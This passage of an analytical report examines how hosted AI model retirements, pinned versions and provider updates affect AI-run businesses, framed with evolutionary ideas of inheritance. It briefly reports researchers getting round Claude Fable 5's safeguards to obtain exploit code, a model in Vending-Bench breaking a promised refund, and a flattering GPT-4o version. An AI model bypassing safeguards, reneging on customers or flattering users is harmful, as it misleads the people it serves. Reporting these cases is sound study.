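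Google follows a different policy on its business cloud, where it blocks new access to a model one month before retirement. After retirement, requests for the model typically return an error. Retirement dates can also differ from those on the Gemini API. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a forum user asks why that model has no shutdown date on the Gemini API but a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on the cloud platform.

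Microsoft's Azure cloud lets customers of OpenAI's models choose among three upgrade policies for a standard deployment, which is a customer's own named copy of the service. Microsoft describes them as follows:

- Upgrade when a new default version appears. Microsoft announces a new default at least two weeks ahead and then moves the deployment to it automatically.
- Upgrade when the current version expires. The deployment stays on its version until the retirement date and then moves automatically.
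- No automatic upgrade. The deployment stays on its version until the retirement date and then stops working.

Microsoft's *Working with models* adds that a deployment with no recorded choice follows the second policy. An owner who selects a version but ignores the upgrade setting will therefore get a different model on the day the chosen one retires. Customers who reserve computing capacity, under what Azure calls provisioned deployments, start the migration themselves and can run the old and new versions side by side while they move their traffic.

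If requests to the retired model fail, the poster shop's agents stop answering customers, and the owner will probably notice within hours. The agents can't fix this themselves because they run on that model, so a person or a separate program has to enter a new model name. If the provider reroutes the requests instead, the shop stays open, but a different model decides the refunds, and an owner who missed the announcement may not find out until the bill or complaints arrive.

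A firm could automate part of its monitoring for retirements. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model list that customers' programs can request, so the shop's harness could check it every night while the old model is still available, then switch to a replacement the owner has already tested.

### How long versions last

Lifespans in the table below run from the date in a version's name, or from the release date if the name has none, to the retirement date the provider set. For the Gemini models, retirement means Google sends requests elsewhere.

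| Version | Version or release date | Retirement date | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
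| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 months |

The table can't show whether the lifespans of OpenAI's models are getting shorter. The four OpenAI versions all have retirement dates within the same three months, so the older ones necessarily lasted longer. The two shortest lifespans are also less drastic than they look, because each model was replaced by a similar one. According to Releasebot, Gemini 4 Argon and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, have the same request format and prices. But Carbon may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which makes its answers slower and more expensive.

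A firm rarely gets to use a model for its whole lifespan. If the poster shop had opened on 1 June 2026 and pinned Claude Opus 4.1, the provider would have announced the model's retirement four days later and retired it 65 days after the shop opened. Pinning protects a firm best if it adopts a model soon after release, when nobody outside the provider has much experience with it.

With one possible exception, these announced dates had held or had not moved by mid-November. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, the date it had given in June, and in mid-November it still listed 30 November for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, an older service for building agents, on the day it had announced a year earlier. It gave notice for GPT-5 on 11 June, and by mid-November the shutdown date was still 11 December. But it had changed the recommended replacement from GPT-5.6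 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, so an owner who tested the suggested successor in August might want to test again. The possible exception is the March 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-tts, a voice model. In August OpenAI listed it as shut down on 23 July, but the November list gives January 2027 as the end date. Either that version stayed available past its original date or one of the lists is wrong.

OpenAI's notice periods are less certain than its dates. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both are general-purpose models that appear to qualify for six. It cited no safety or compliance concern, or any other reason, for the shorter period. Customers who had planned on six months to test a replacement had only three.

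Gemini 2.5 had the most confusing retirement. In June 2026 Google listed 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date for the Pro and Flash versions. Months before that date, users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported errors indicating that the model was no longer available. Several had critical services offline. The models then came back, but Google gave no explanation in the thread. On 18 September Google said the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. Forty-five days later it deprecated Pro and Flash. Both remained available past the October date, but a firm relying on Google's published plans would have had to change its own plans at least twice.

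### Changes that pinning can't prevent

Pinning gives a firm time to choose and test a successor, but the firm must still switch before the retirement date. Sometimes there is no obvious successor. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down its Sora 2 video models and their API on 24 September, and its notice lists no replacement. A firm that sold short videos made with Sora would have had six months to find another provider or change its business.

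Fine-tuning gives a firm more influence over a hosted model but doesn't make the model any more permanent. The customer supplies examples of good answers, and the provider trains the model further on them. Suppose the poster shop has OpenAI fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 2,000 past refund decisions. The agents may then need fewer written instructions, because the training has built the shop's policy into a custom version of the model. The shop owns the examples, but the altered weights stay on OpenAI's machines.

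OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with the model they came from. The shop's special version would therefore end with GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Normally the owner could fine-tune a newer model on the same examples, but OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning:

1. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service.
2. On 2 July it excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
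3. On 6 January 2027 existing customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs.

The last date falls eight days before GPT-4.1 retires. After that, the shop can still put examples into its prompts or take them to another company, but it can no longer use OpenAI's self-serve platform to train a new model on its policy. The shop's training therefore depends on how long the provider serves the old model and whether it offers training on the new one.

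A firm can also break when the provider changes the interface, meaning the format and settings a request may use. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now gets an error. Under older API versions, newer models (Claude 4.7 and later) already rejected any temperature other than the default. A shop that set a low temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep its code unchanged while it stayed on an older API version and an older model. But the recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5 is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rejects that setting, so the retirement forces the shop to change its code as well as its model.

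Google also deprecated temperature and related settings in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, accepts no custom temperature. OpenAI withholds log probabilities for Astra, so customers can't monitor it with the one-token test that Chauvin and colleagues developed.

Some firms have stored their own prompts and workflows with the provider, and these services can also be retired. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for reusable prompts, which customers kept on its servers and called up by an identifier, and for Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing groups of agents. OpenAI tells customers to move the prompts into their own code. The text of a prompt is easy to copy if someone does it before the shutdown, but rebuilding an Agent Builder workflow could take longer.

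Even an announced fix can change a model's results while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how they processed images and advised affected customers to rerun their tests. After such a fix, the poster shop's agent might recognise damage in a customer's photograph that it would have missed the day before. The owner probably wouldn't object, but some customers would receive refunds that earlier customers with similar photographs had not.

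### Why providers retire models

Keeping an old model available ties up expensive hardware, because its weights have to stay in the memory of the provider's chips even if few customers use it. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones, and Google gave the same reason in September for restricting the 2.5 models to existing users. OpenAI cites safer and more capable successors, declining use, reliability and simpler choices for developers. Its exception for safety concerns is also reasonable, since a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to serve the model for another six months. But customers can't verify the reason, and OpenAI sets no limit on how quickly it may act.

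Anthropic is unusually open about the downsides of retiring models. It acknowledges that users who value a particular model must move to another and that researchers can no longer repeat or compare studies. It also lists risks to safety and to model welfare, meaning the models' possible interests. Individual users can become attached to a model just as businesses can, which OpenAI found in 2025 when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and soon brought it back.

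To reduce these downsides, Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term, and it hopes to make past models available again someday. But for now, a firm that depended on a retired model can't send it requests or obtain a copy.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning machines set aside for them. It publishes no price on the page and refers customers to its sales team. A large firm that has built its business around one model might find this worthwhile, but a poster shop with $1,000 in the bank almost certainly could not afford it.

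The remaining way to avoid a forced retirement is to run an open-weight model on the firm's own server, where no provider can withdraw it. TecAdmin (2026), in a calendar of upcoming retirements, recommends this for work that doesn't need the newest model. The firm has to pay for and maintain the hardware, though, and its model will fall behind the newer ones that competitors rent.

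## Simultaneous change and the unequal effects of one update

Two poster shops that rent the same hosted model can receive its successor months apart if one uses an alias and the other has pinned a version. It is therefore only partly true that a provider changes a model for all its customers at once. Two numbers show how simultaneous a particular change is:

- The share is the number of firms whose model changes, divided by the number of firms in the whole population.
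- The spread is the number of days between the date by which a tenth of the affected firms have changed and the date by which nine-tenths have. Leaving out the earliest and latest tenth keeps a few stragglers from dominating the figure.

### A thousand firms and one new default

Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI-run firms rent a model from the same provider, 400 through an alias and 200 on a pinned version. The provider points the alias to a new model and announces that it will retire the old one in 200 days. The 400 alias users switch the same day. The pinned firms test the new model at their own pace, and one switches each day until the retirement date.

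| Group | Firms | Share of all firms | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias users | 400 | 40% | 0 days |
| Pinned firms | 200 | 20% | 160 days |
| All affected firms | 600 | 60% | 140 days |

The 140-day spread for all affected firms is misleading on its own because two-thirds of them changed on a single morning. Reporting the groups separately is better. The other 400 firms rent elsewhere and don't change, so they are a useful comparison for working out what the update did.

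### What spreads the dates and what concentrates them

The date of a change depends on the customer's cloud and the service they use on it, as well as on whether they pinned a version. Kore.ai's *Deprecation Notice*, written for users of its customer-service software, explains how Microsoft retired older versions of GPT-4o on Azure. Customers with pay-as-you-go Standard deployments lost those versions on 31 March 2026. Customers with three other types of deployment had until 1 October, as did Standard customers who had pinned a later version of GPT-4o in time. For Standard customers who did nothing, GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o. If their prompts used the max_tokens setting, their requests failed until they renamed it.

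Staged rollouts also spread out the dates on which users receive an update, though usually by much less. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, reached all ChatGPT users within about a day.

Defaults have the opposite effect, since all customers who have made no choice move together. Automation platforms can also cause many customers to change models around the same date. Make, for example, lets customers build automatic workflows, which it calls scenarios, from ready-made modules. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that scenarios using either model would fail after that date, and named one replacement for each. Affected users had to edit the modules themselves, but they all had the same deadline and suggested replacements.

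Kore.ai manages the connection for customers who use its built-in link to Azure and its standard prompts, so they don't have to do anything, but they also don't decide when to move to a new model. The company has also pushed its own changes. In November 2025 it moved all existing applications of its search product to new embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a program can compare passages by meaning. It warned that results might appear in a different order and let no one opt out. Customers of such a platform can therefore receive the same change on the same day without a contract with the company that made the model.

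Large companies have the same problem internally. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which presents one company's method for choosing replacements, puts the cycle of retirement and migration at roughly 12 months. Each retirement affects every product the company has built on the model.

### How quickly customers move

Real customers often don't use their time before a shutdown as well as the pinned firms in the example used their 200 days. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for edits that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared the dates of those edits with the providers' announcements. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82 per cent of these migrations came after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days late. Of the late ones, only 9 per cent came within a week of the shutdown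 and 55 per cent within three months.

If the 200 pinned firms behaved this way, 164 of them would still be sending requests to the old model on its last day. The provider could reroute those requests, which would change the model for all 164 firms at once, or let them fail, in which case the firms would all stop on the same day and restart over the following weeks and months. Pinning spreads out the dates of the change only among firms that switch models before the deadline.

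These figures probably exaggerate how long a working shop would stay closed. Kim's data come from public code, which includes hobby projects and programs that nobody was using, and a shop losing sales would presumably act faster. Two people who read a sample of the late migrations classed 40 per cent as repairs to something broken, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest as tidying up. However, popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, and projects that had already been through a retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

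Longer notice seems to help. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, each with about 60 days' notice, programmers made 25 times as many of these edits as in an average week beforehand. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13 per cent of migrations were late. But customers leaving that API had to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have encouraged them to plan. The shutdown date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash moved, and its customers left at a steady rate with no rush at the end.

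Among migrations with a named destination, only 8 per cent were to a different provider. In another 16 per cent, the customer added a second provider. In most of the others, the customer moved to the successor that the provider had recommended, so customers who had shared one model usually shared the next.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from every customer that Friday. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

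The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic maintains that this was routine defensive work and that several weaker models could do the same. The government's reasoning is less clear, because Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern.

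Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. A script run by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), which sent the model a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead. His log covers only one account, but it suggests that firms using Fable 5 lost access within hours of each other at most. Neither pinning the model's name nor Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice would have helped. A harness could have kept a firm open by switching to Opus 4.8 or another provider's model when it received the error.

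The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. Customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited longer, so the return was less simultaneous than the withdrawal. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often, which then go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. A poster shop would hardly notice this change, but a firm that sells software repairs might find a different model doing part of its work.

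Anthropic did not publish how many businesses were affected. Few could have come to depend on a three-day-old model, but the same order applied to an older model would have stopped many more.

### A withdrawal aimed at one customer

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX concerned a single customer, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models that SpaceX had bought on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to the editor on 12 November and would give it no new models before then. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and accused Elon Musk's companies of having violated contracts before. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

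OpenAI never carried out the plan. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement added protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

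The share of firms affected in this case depends on which firms one counts. Cursor is the only direct customer of OpenAI that would have lost access. But every firm that reached OpenAI's models through Cursor would have lost them on the same day, except those that used their own OpenAI accounts. The effect on competition would also have differed from the Fable 5 case. A general withdrawal takes the model from a firm and from its rivals that use it, whereas Cursor's rivals would have kept OpenAI's models.

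### Cases that a better model gets wrong

The same update can affect two firms differently even if they receive it at the same time, partly because an update that improves a model on average usually makes it worse at some tasks.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the poster shop's owner tests both models on 100 old refund requests. The old model handles 80 correctly and the new one 84, a gain of four. The new model may have corrected ten of the old one's 20 mistakes but mishandled six of the 80 requests that the old one got right. The owner can't see those six negative flips by comparing only the overall scores.

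Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all cases:

negative flip rate = negative flips / all cases = 6/100 = 6%.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right:

negative flip rate = negative flips / cases the old model got right = 6/80 = 7.5%.

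Both the definition and the type of task matter when comparing studies. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates of more than 60 per cent for some updates of open-weight models, but notes that summaries produce many flips because their scores respond to small changes in wording.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured flips in commercial models more carefully. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. For example, a fall from 45 right answers out of 50 to 30 would count. When they randomly shuffled the answers between the two models being compared, almost no questions met this standard.

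| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
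| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison contains both reliable gains and reliable losses. A firm whose work resembles the 17 per cent of mathematics questions on which GPT-5.5 did better would benefit from the update, while one whose work resembles the 6 per cent on which it did worse would be harmed. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests hard enough to leave room for change, so outcomes on routine refund requests may well change less often.

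The 3.9-point fall in instruction following almost disappears when the scoring ignores small differences in format. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about as good as before but met the exact format less often. This would hardly matter to a shop whose customers read the answers, but some orders would fail if a program that accepts only one format passes the answers to the printer.

Negative flips also occur in updates that Google has imposed on its customers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Google moved all remaining users from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. With one of the prompts tested, 2.3 per cent of cases regressed between those two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but it failed on 5.7 per cent of the cases that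 the older model had got right. Regression rates were much higher with another prompt for nearly every family of models.

### The same update under different prompts

A firm controls its own prompts, and prompts influence the result, so one update can affect firms differently. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied this by having five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used 1,000 comments from a public website and 174 discussions from GitHub, and wrote four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed explanation of toxicity, and a short instruction with two examples. They treated each of the ten possible pairs of an older and a newer model as an update.

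Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the combinations of prompt and update, and most of those falls were larger than 5 per cent. In 55 per cent of updates, some prompts improved while others got worse at the same task. One such update, from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the June version, reached everyone who used the model's general name. On the website comments, accuracy with the short instruction fell from 76.7 to 67.1 per cent, while accuracy with the two examples rose from 73.3 to 77.4 per cent. Two firms in the same business that both used the general name would have seen opposite results if only one had included the examples.

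The accuracy figures for the website comments need caution because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9 per cent, higher than any of the models. A fall in accuracy may therefore mainly mean that a model had become more likely to call a comment toxic, much as GPT-4's answers on prime numbers partly reflected which answer it tended to guess. The GitHub discussions were more evenly split between toxic and non-toxic, and the updates affected the prompts differently there too. These models are now several generations old, and the size of the effects may have changed.

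Later studies, which moved prompts and harnesses between models, differ on how much a firm loses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the others, using a test of whether one statement follows from another. Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average compared with each model's ordinary prompt. The loss was small, but it means the benefit of tuning a prompt rarely carried over to another model.

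*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers used an automatic process to improve a coding agent's harness while the agent ran on GPT-5.4, then moved the harness unchanged to three other models and two other GPT-5.4 reasoning settings. The harness helped in all five cases. The gain was 7.3 percentage points at the original GPT-5.4 setting and 2.3 at each of the other two, so much of the benefit was specific to the original setting, even within one model.

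The harness can also change how much a firm gains from an update. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) compares models on long office tasks in several languages. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 79.7 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and Opus 4.8 completed 92.3 per cent. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, they completed 61.2 and 69.8 per cent. The update therefore added 12.6 points in Claude Code but 8.6 in Codex. A firm using Opus 4.8 in Codex would still have done worse than one still using Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. For GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, the choice of harness made almost no difference.

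Firms also differ in how much work a change requires. In Kim's data, the median migration added 6 lines of code if the program only sent prompts, 63 if it used agents or tools, and 693 if it relied on a fine-tuned model. Some customers have no equivalent replacement. A user in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* runs a fine-tuned version of that model on large batches of requests, a combination that Google's documentation doesn't support for Gemini 3 and later models. But practice can reduce the work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration and a couple of weeks once it had a fixed procedure and a set of tests.

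### Old records and a new model

When an agent that has been running for months switches to a new model, its existing records can affect how that model behaves. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents sequences of linked tasks in which later decisions depended on earlier ones, such as buying compatible products within a budget. Partway through, they replaced the model but kept the full history, including the old model's reasoning. They then compared the new model's results on the remaining tasks with its results on the same tasks when it had done the whole sequence itself.

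A weak model generally did better after taking over a strong model's history, and a strong model did worse after taking over a weak one's. Earlier mistakes explain only part of this, because the pattern remained among runs with the same record of successes and failures. The new model also began to behave more like the old one. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both only slightly more often than the smaller model.

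When the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, its average score was 23.7 with the smaller model's full history and 29.9 with summaries of it, although it would have scored higher still with a history of its own. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, summaries lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7, perhaps because they left out useful examples or facts. These were open-weight models on simulated tasks, and the poster shop's memory file is closer to a summary than to a full transcript. Even so, two shops that receive the same upgrade could get different results because their old agents had different habits.

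Whether the records outweigh the new model's own tendencies seems to depend on the model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored information and measured how often each remained compliant under pressure. Switching between GLM and Gemma changed the rate by 3.3 percentage points, and switching between Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The stored information had a clear effect on Gemma and almost none on GLM. Likewise, one model may apply a written refund policy consistently and another slightly less so.

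### Replacing the model in agent-run shops

Project Vend is the best-known case of an agent-run shop that changed models. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts freely and sold metal cubes below cost. For the next phase, the companies moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that results in this phase were much better, with few loss-making weeks.

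The newer models may account for much of the improvement, but the companies also changed many other things. They gave the agent better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added another agent as its chief executive. The shop also opened in other cities. Anthropic thought the written procedures helped considerably. Because so much changed at once and no second shop stayed on the old model, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

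Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, removes most of these complications. In its second version, every model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year with the same tools and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about $3,800 on average, Claude Opus 4.5 with about $5,000, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about $8,000. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Earlier agents tended to be too generous, so a change of model can alter how a shop treats its customers as well as how much it earns. However, the instructions told every model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and a real shop's owner might word them more carefully.

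The simulation doesn't reproduce an update, because each model begins with an empty business and never takes over another model's suppliers, promises and notes. To isolate the effect of a replacement, Andon Labs would have to copy the records of a running shop and operate two versions side by side, one on the old model and one on the new. If the old model were hosted, Andon Labs could do this only until the provider retired it.

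## Inheritance within a lineage and change imposed from outside

A side-by-side test of two models would separate what a shop's records contribute from what the model contributes. A daughter firm can inherit the records but not the model, which the owner can't copy. To open a daughter of the poster shop, the owner copies the instructions, the memory file and the name of the hosted model.

### What counts as inheritance

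Inheritance requires reproduction, which *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) sketches in three parts: a new individual appears, one or more particular existing individuals play the main role in producing it, and it is of the same kind as they are. Copying the poster shop into a new account satisfies all three. If a stranger sets up a poster shop from scratch and rents the same model, the new shop has no parent, however similar its answers are, because no existing shop produced it.

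Lineage-based inheritance is resemblance between two firms that exists because one came from the other. For a trait that changes at some point, the idea can be made exact. A daughter firm inherits the change from its parent if:

1. someone made the daughter by copying or splitting the parent;
2. the change had already happened in the parent by then; and
3. a daughter built from the parent's records as they stood before the change would lack it.

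The last condition can be tested with a backup. Suppose an agent at the poster shop shortens the refund limit from thirty days to twenty in May, and the owner opens a daughter shop in June. A daughter built from April's backup would still allow thirty days, so the June daughter inherited the shorter limit. Now suppose the instructions stay the same, but the provider updates the model in May and the agents stop making exceptions for sad stories. A daughter built from April's backup would call the same updated model as the June daughter and be just as strict, so the strictness is not inherited.

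A daughter firm inherits its parent's choice of model as of the backup it was built from. If the parent moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, a daughter built from April's backup would still call OpenAI. Any later change the provider makes to the model under the same name comes from outside the lineage.

A model's retirement can remain an outside change or become an inherited one. If the provider reroutes requests from the old name, the shop's records stay the same and its daughters inherit no change. If requests to the old name fail, the owner has to write a new name into the records, and later daughters inherit that edit even though the provider forced it.

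The 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses a looser standard, "retention", which includes both adapting an AI from previous versions and learning from other AIs. By that standard, a shop that copies a rival's refund page has retained something. The narrower standard suits the argument about AI-run firms better, because Patel expects successful firms to produce more firms like themselves, and a policy that any rival can copy gives no special advantage to a firm's own descendants.

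### Four tests

Four questions help to tell an inherited change from an update.

| Test | Change inherited within a lineage | Provider-pushed update |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the new trait arise? | In one firm's own layer | On the provider's side |
| How does it spread? | Through new daughter firms | Through existing customers, by dates the provider sets |
| Does it follow descent? | Yes, from a firm to its later descendants | No, it reaches related and unrelated customers |
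| Who can reverse it? | Each firm, for itself | The provider, for all its customers |

A trait sometimes comes partly from within a lineage and partly from outside it. OpenAI used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a provider also trains on some shops' conversations, those shops' habits may return to them in the next version, which also goes to shops that contributed nothing.

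How fast a trait spreads can help show whether it was inherited or imposed from outside. If every shop with the twenty-day limit founds one daughter shop a month and none closes, a single shop becomes 1,024 in ten months. An alias update can reach that many in a morning. But pinned versions and separate cloud schedules can stretch an update over months, so slow spread doesn't prove inheritance.

Descent is the most informative test of whether a change was inherited or imposed from outside. Daughter shops copy their parent's model name, so customers of one provider tend to sit on the same branches of the family tree, and an update can look inherited. Checking older relatives helps distinguish the two, because a new instruction in one shop doesn't pass back to its parent or across to a sister shop that the parent founded earlier, while an update reaches all three if they call the same model.

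OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for everyone. A shop that dislikes an update can only add an instruction to counteract it, switch models, or return to a pinned version if the provider still serves one. If the poster shop regrets its twenty-day limit, its agent can restore the thirty days immediately, but existing daughters keep the shorter limit until someone changes their records too.

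The tests don't always give the same result. An owner of fifty shops could edit all their instructions on the same afternoon. The change would come from outside each shop and reach them all regardless of descent, but it would also be stored in every shop's records, and later daughters would inherit it.

### Transformational and variational evolution

*The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) distinguishes two ways a population can change over time. In transformational evolution, the population changes because every member does. The paper's example is the stars, each of which passes through the main sequence, becomes a red giant, then a white dwarf, and finally burns out. In variational evolution, members can stay as they are while the mix changes, because some types persist and multiply and others disappear. Levins and Lewontin credit Darwin with this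 idea and know of no historical process besides the evolution of living things that works this way.

The share of strict poster shops could change in either way. In the earlier calculation, it rose from 50 to 69 per cent in two generations, although no shop changed its policy. An update that makes every generous shop strict raises the share to 100 per cent without any shop closing or founding a daughter shop. An observer who sees only the shares before and after can't tell how much of a rise came from each process. The Price equation provides a way to separate them.

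Provider-pushed updates meet only half of the definition of transformational evolution, so "imposed transformation" would be a more accurate name. In the theories that Levins and Lewontin describe, the causes of change lie inside each member, and the stages follow a fixed order because each one is a precondition for the next. The outside world does little more than start or block the process. An update comes from outside and needn't follow any order. A firm on a pinned version may skip the next version, and OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users back to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

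Levins and Lewontin also class all theories of human history as transformational, which is disputable. *Culture does evolve* (2005), a reply to a later article by Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin, argues that heritable variation and competitive selection of information underlie cultural change as well as biological evolution. Selection and transformation could operate at once among AI-run firms, with competition sorting shops by their written policies while the provider transforms the model they all use.

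### Four descriptions of an update

The vocabulary of evolutionary biology offers several ways to describe an update, and each captures something real.

The simplest way to classify a provider's model update is as a change in the firm's environment, like a rise in postage. The firm neither owns the model nor passes it on, and the update doesn't alter the firm's records. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model with a similar separation between environment and inheritance. All individuals face the same environmental state, which determines which actions succeed, while each lineage has its own inherited behaviour.

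This description also helps explain why one update affects firms differently. Levins and Lewontin discuss fruit flies, whose eyes normally have about 1,100 light-receptor cells if the flies develop at 15°C but only 750 at 30°C. Two mutations, Ultrabar and Infrabar, both reduce the number, but they respond to temperature in opposite directions, so neither gives the larger eye at every temperature. Biologists call the relation between environment and outcome for one genotype its norm of reaction. Prompts can respond to model updates in a similar way. In the tests by Ma, Yang and Kästner, a single update made a short instruction less accurate and a version with two examples more accurate, which reversed their ranking.

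The objection is that the hosted model affects the firm much more than a rise in postage does, because it determines the firm's words, prices and refunds. If the model belongs to the environment, all that remains of the firm is its own layer, which can't answer a customer. The fruit flies weaken this objection somewhat, since temperature also helps to build the fly's eye. But unlike a grown fly, the poster shop can't act on its own.

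If the model is to a firm roughly what genes are to an organism, an update looks more like a mutation in every firm at once. It changes the basis of each firm's behaviour, and shops that open afterwards behave in the new way too. Levins and Lewontin explain that mutations are random in the sense that their causes are unrelated to what the organism needs. Likewise, a provider doesn't retrain its model because one poster shop grants too many refunds.

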